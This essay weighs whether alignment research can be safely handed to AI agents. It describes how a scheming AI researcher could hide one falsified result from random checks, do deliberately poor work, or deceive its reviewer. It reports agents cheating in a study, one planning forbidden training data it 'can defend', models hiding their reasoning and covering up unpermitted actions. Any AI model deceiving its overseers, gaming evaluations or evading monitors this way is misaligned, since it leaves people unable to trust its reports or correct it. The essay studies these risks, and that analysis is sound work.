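Agents' success on problems with clear scores may do little to speed up alignment research overall. In the illustrative case, people do 30% of the alignment work. Suppose they do 5% of the half that has clear scores and 55% of the half that doesn't. Even if agents finished all the clearly scored work instantly, the overall speedup would rise only from 3.3 to 3.6. To go much faster, people would have to do less of the work that lacks clear scores.

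Carlsmith thinks they could, and that the well-scored work is the way to get there. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work can be judged by whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, experts have to interpret experiments and test hypotheses, but they have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, no experiment can settle the matter in time, so people can only think and argue, and they often still disagree.

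Much of alignment research is normal science by this definition. For example, researchers can train a model to hide a goal and then see which methods uncover it. Carlsmith considers this work as checkable as biology or physics, and faster to do, because researchers can examine every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. Other alignment work is conceptual, such as deciding which dangers to plan for or whether the evidence shows that a model is safe enough to release.

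He proposes automating the experimental part first and using it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual part. In one such experiment, researchers would leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory would then try to get the correct results out of the AI, using methods such as making two copies debate. The researchers running the experiment would already know the results, so they could see which methods work. In another experiment, researchers would train an AI on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still mark, and use the pattern to predict how it will behave on problems that people can't mark.

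Carlsmith also points out that the AI in this plan only needs to be as good as the best human researchers, which is much easier to check than superintelligence. Companies that want AI to do biology or business strategy have to solve similar checking problems, so alignment researchers won't be working on them alone. He concludes that there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that it could fail in many ways.

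### Convincing but wrong

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. They argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research intends to deceive anyone.

Part of the argument is about errors in single studies. Developers train AI on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI also makes mistakes that a human reviewer might not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model being evaluated that it is taking a test. Reviewers have already caught agents overstating their results in AI research, and they may have missed other cases.

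The other part is about combining studies that are each sound on their own terms. Suppose ten studies look for signs that a model is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Each study would miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten would miss it about once in 10 million cases. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would miss it together. If the model was as likely to be scheming as not before the studies, the chance that it is scheming after ten clean results is

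0.05 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 4.8%

instead of about one in 10 million. A hundred more studies with the same assumption would leave it at 4.8%. This matters a great deal for automated research, because copies of one AI share the same training and can produce a great many studies that are wrong in the same way.

Other sciences have made large shared mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on correcting their mistakes this way, because people might discover a mistake by releasing a dangerous model.

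The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Carlsmith also worries most about conceptual work, and he accepts that there may be no second try after a flawed safety case. They differ mainly on whether methods that work where people know the answer can be trusted where they don't. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure this kind of generalisation without being able to judge the final task. They also think breaking a hard question into easier ones helps less than it seems, because some pieces still need difficult judgements and errors in the pieces are correlated.

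Their case rests mostly on reasoning. They don't measure how many errors in automated alignment research go unnoticed, or whether there are more than in human research, but they suggest ways to find out. One is to have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many a human team with AI help can find. Until someone does this on a large scale, the 30% in the illustrative case could be too high or too low.

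### When the researcher may mislead

So far, the errors have been unintentional, as when the A-Lab's automatic scoring misread powders. King writes that nature can be hard to understand but "is honest" and doesn't strategically deceive the scientist, which he considers an important advantage of doing science with AI. An AI that does alignment research might strategically deceive the scientist. It could also be studying models very much like itself, in which case both the AI and the models it studies would have a reason to mislead.

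Random checks can catch honest mistakes because these are scattered through a laboratory's results, but they are likely to miss a single deliberate falsification. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 results and falsifies only the one that determines whether a model is safe to release. Experts who check 50 results at random have a 5% chance of including it. They can choose to check the most important results, but an AI that knows this could hide the problem in a minor piece of code that those results depend on. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's work, where a review that catches innocent bugs may miss the ones the employee is trying to hide.

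An AI could also do poor research on purpose, and people might see that the research was poor without realizing that the AI could have done better.

Research agents already show small signs of deliberate deception. Chen and colleagues used a monitor to search all 1,601 attempts in their study for cheating, and confirmed it in 39. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. One agent planned to use training data that imitated a test, which the rules forbade, and reasoned that "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of these eight attempts ranked near the top.

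The 39 cases, or 2.4%, are only the ones the monitor found. The monitor was the same model as the agents, Opus 4.8, so it may share their blind spots. It worked partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, where they tended to state what they were doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating but warns that this might not be true of future models. That concern has grown since August. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

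Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce solutions that are more effective but less aligned than those of single agents. This may add to the difficulty of automating alignment research, which would probably use very large teams.

The AI doing the research will not necessarily be scheming. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that models of the time were scheming, and he thinks the first models able to do top-level alignment research may not be either, especially if they arrive soon and resemble today's. If they are scheming, he would first look for another plan. As a temporary last resort, people might still use them for work that can be checked very strictly, while blocking other ways they could do damage.

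### Three ways to close the gap

Developers could improve automated checking, give alignment more compute, or slow capability work down. The table applies the illustrative assumptions to each.

| Change | Capability speedup | Alignment speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 3.3 |
| Better checking: people do 10% of alignment work instead of 30% | 17 | 9.2 |
| More compute: AI does its share of alignment work 1,000 times faster | 17 | 3.3 |
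| Slower capability work: each generation waits for alignment | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Better checking does the most to speed up alignment research itself. Machine-checked proofs have improved checking in mathematics, but nobody knows how to write "this model is safe" as a theorem. More realistic options are tests the agents never see, debates between AIs, and tools that examine a model's internal activity instead of its words. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted its work towards these tools. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI distil a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check, chosen so that someone who knew only those studies could predict the rest. All of these methods could make matters worse if developers trust them too early, because cutting the human share of the work from 30% to 10% is dangerous if the 20% removed was catching real errors.

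More compute would help in practice because some checking uses it, although it appears to make no difference in the table, where people are the bottleneck. In the example with three-day attempts, tripling the number of agents and chips would cut the 90 days to 30. More compute also allows repeated runs and longer audits. If a company's supply of chips is fixed, every chip it moves to alignment also slows its capability work a little. Companies may be reluctant to make that trade. When Leike left OpenAI, he said his team had at times struggled for compute, despite the promised 20%.

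Slowing capability work is the only one of the three that doesn't require a research breakthrough. In the illustrative case, a company that waited 90 days after developing each generation, until the alignment work was done, would still move 3.3 times as fast as it did before automation, but a competitor that didn't wait would move 17 times as fast. Carlsmith is pessimistic about long global pauses for this sort of reason, which is partly why he wants to automate alignment research. But he thinks restraint would remain extremely important even if automation worked, because rushing the research during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous.

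Waiting also requires some way to know when the alignment work is finished. A company that had relied on the blackmail test would have stopped waiting when Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed.
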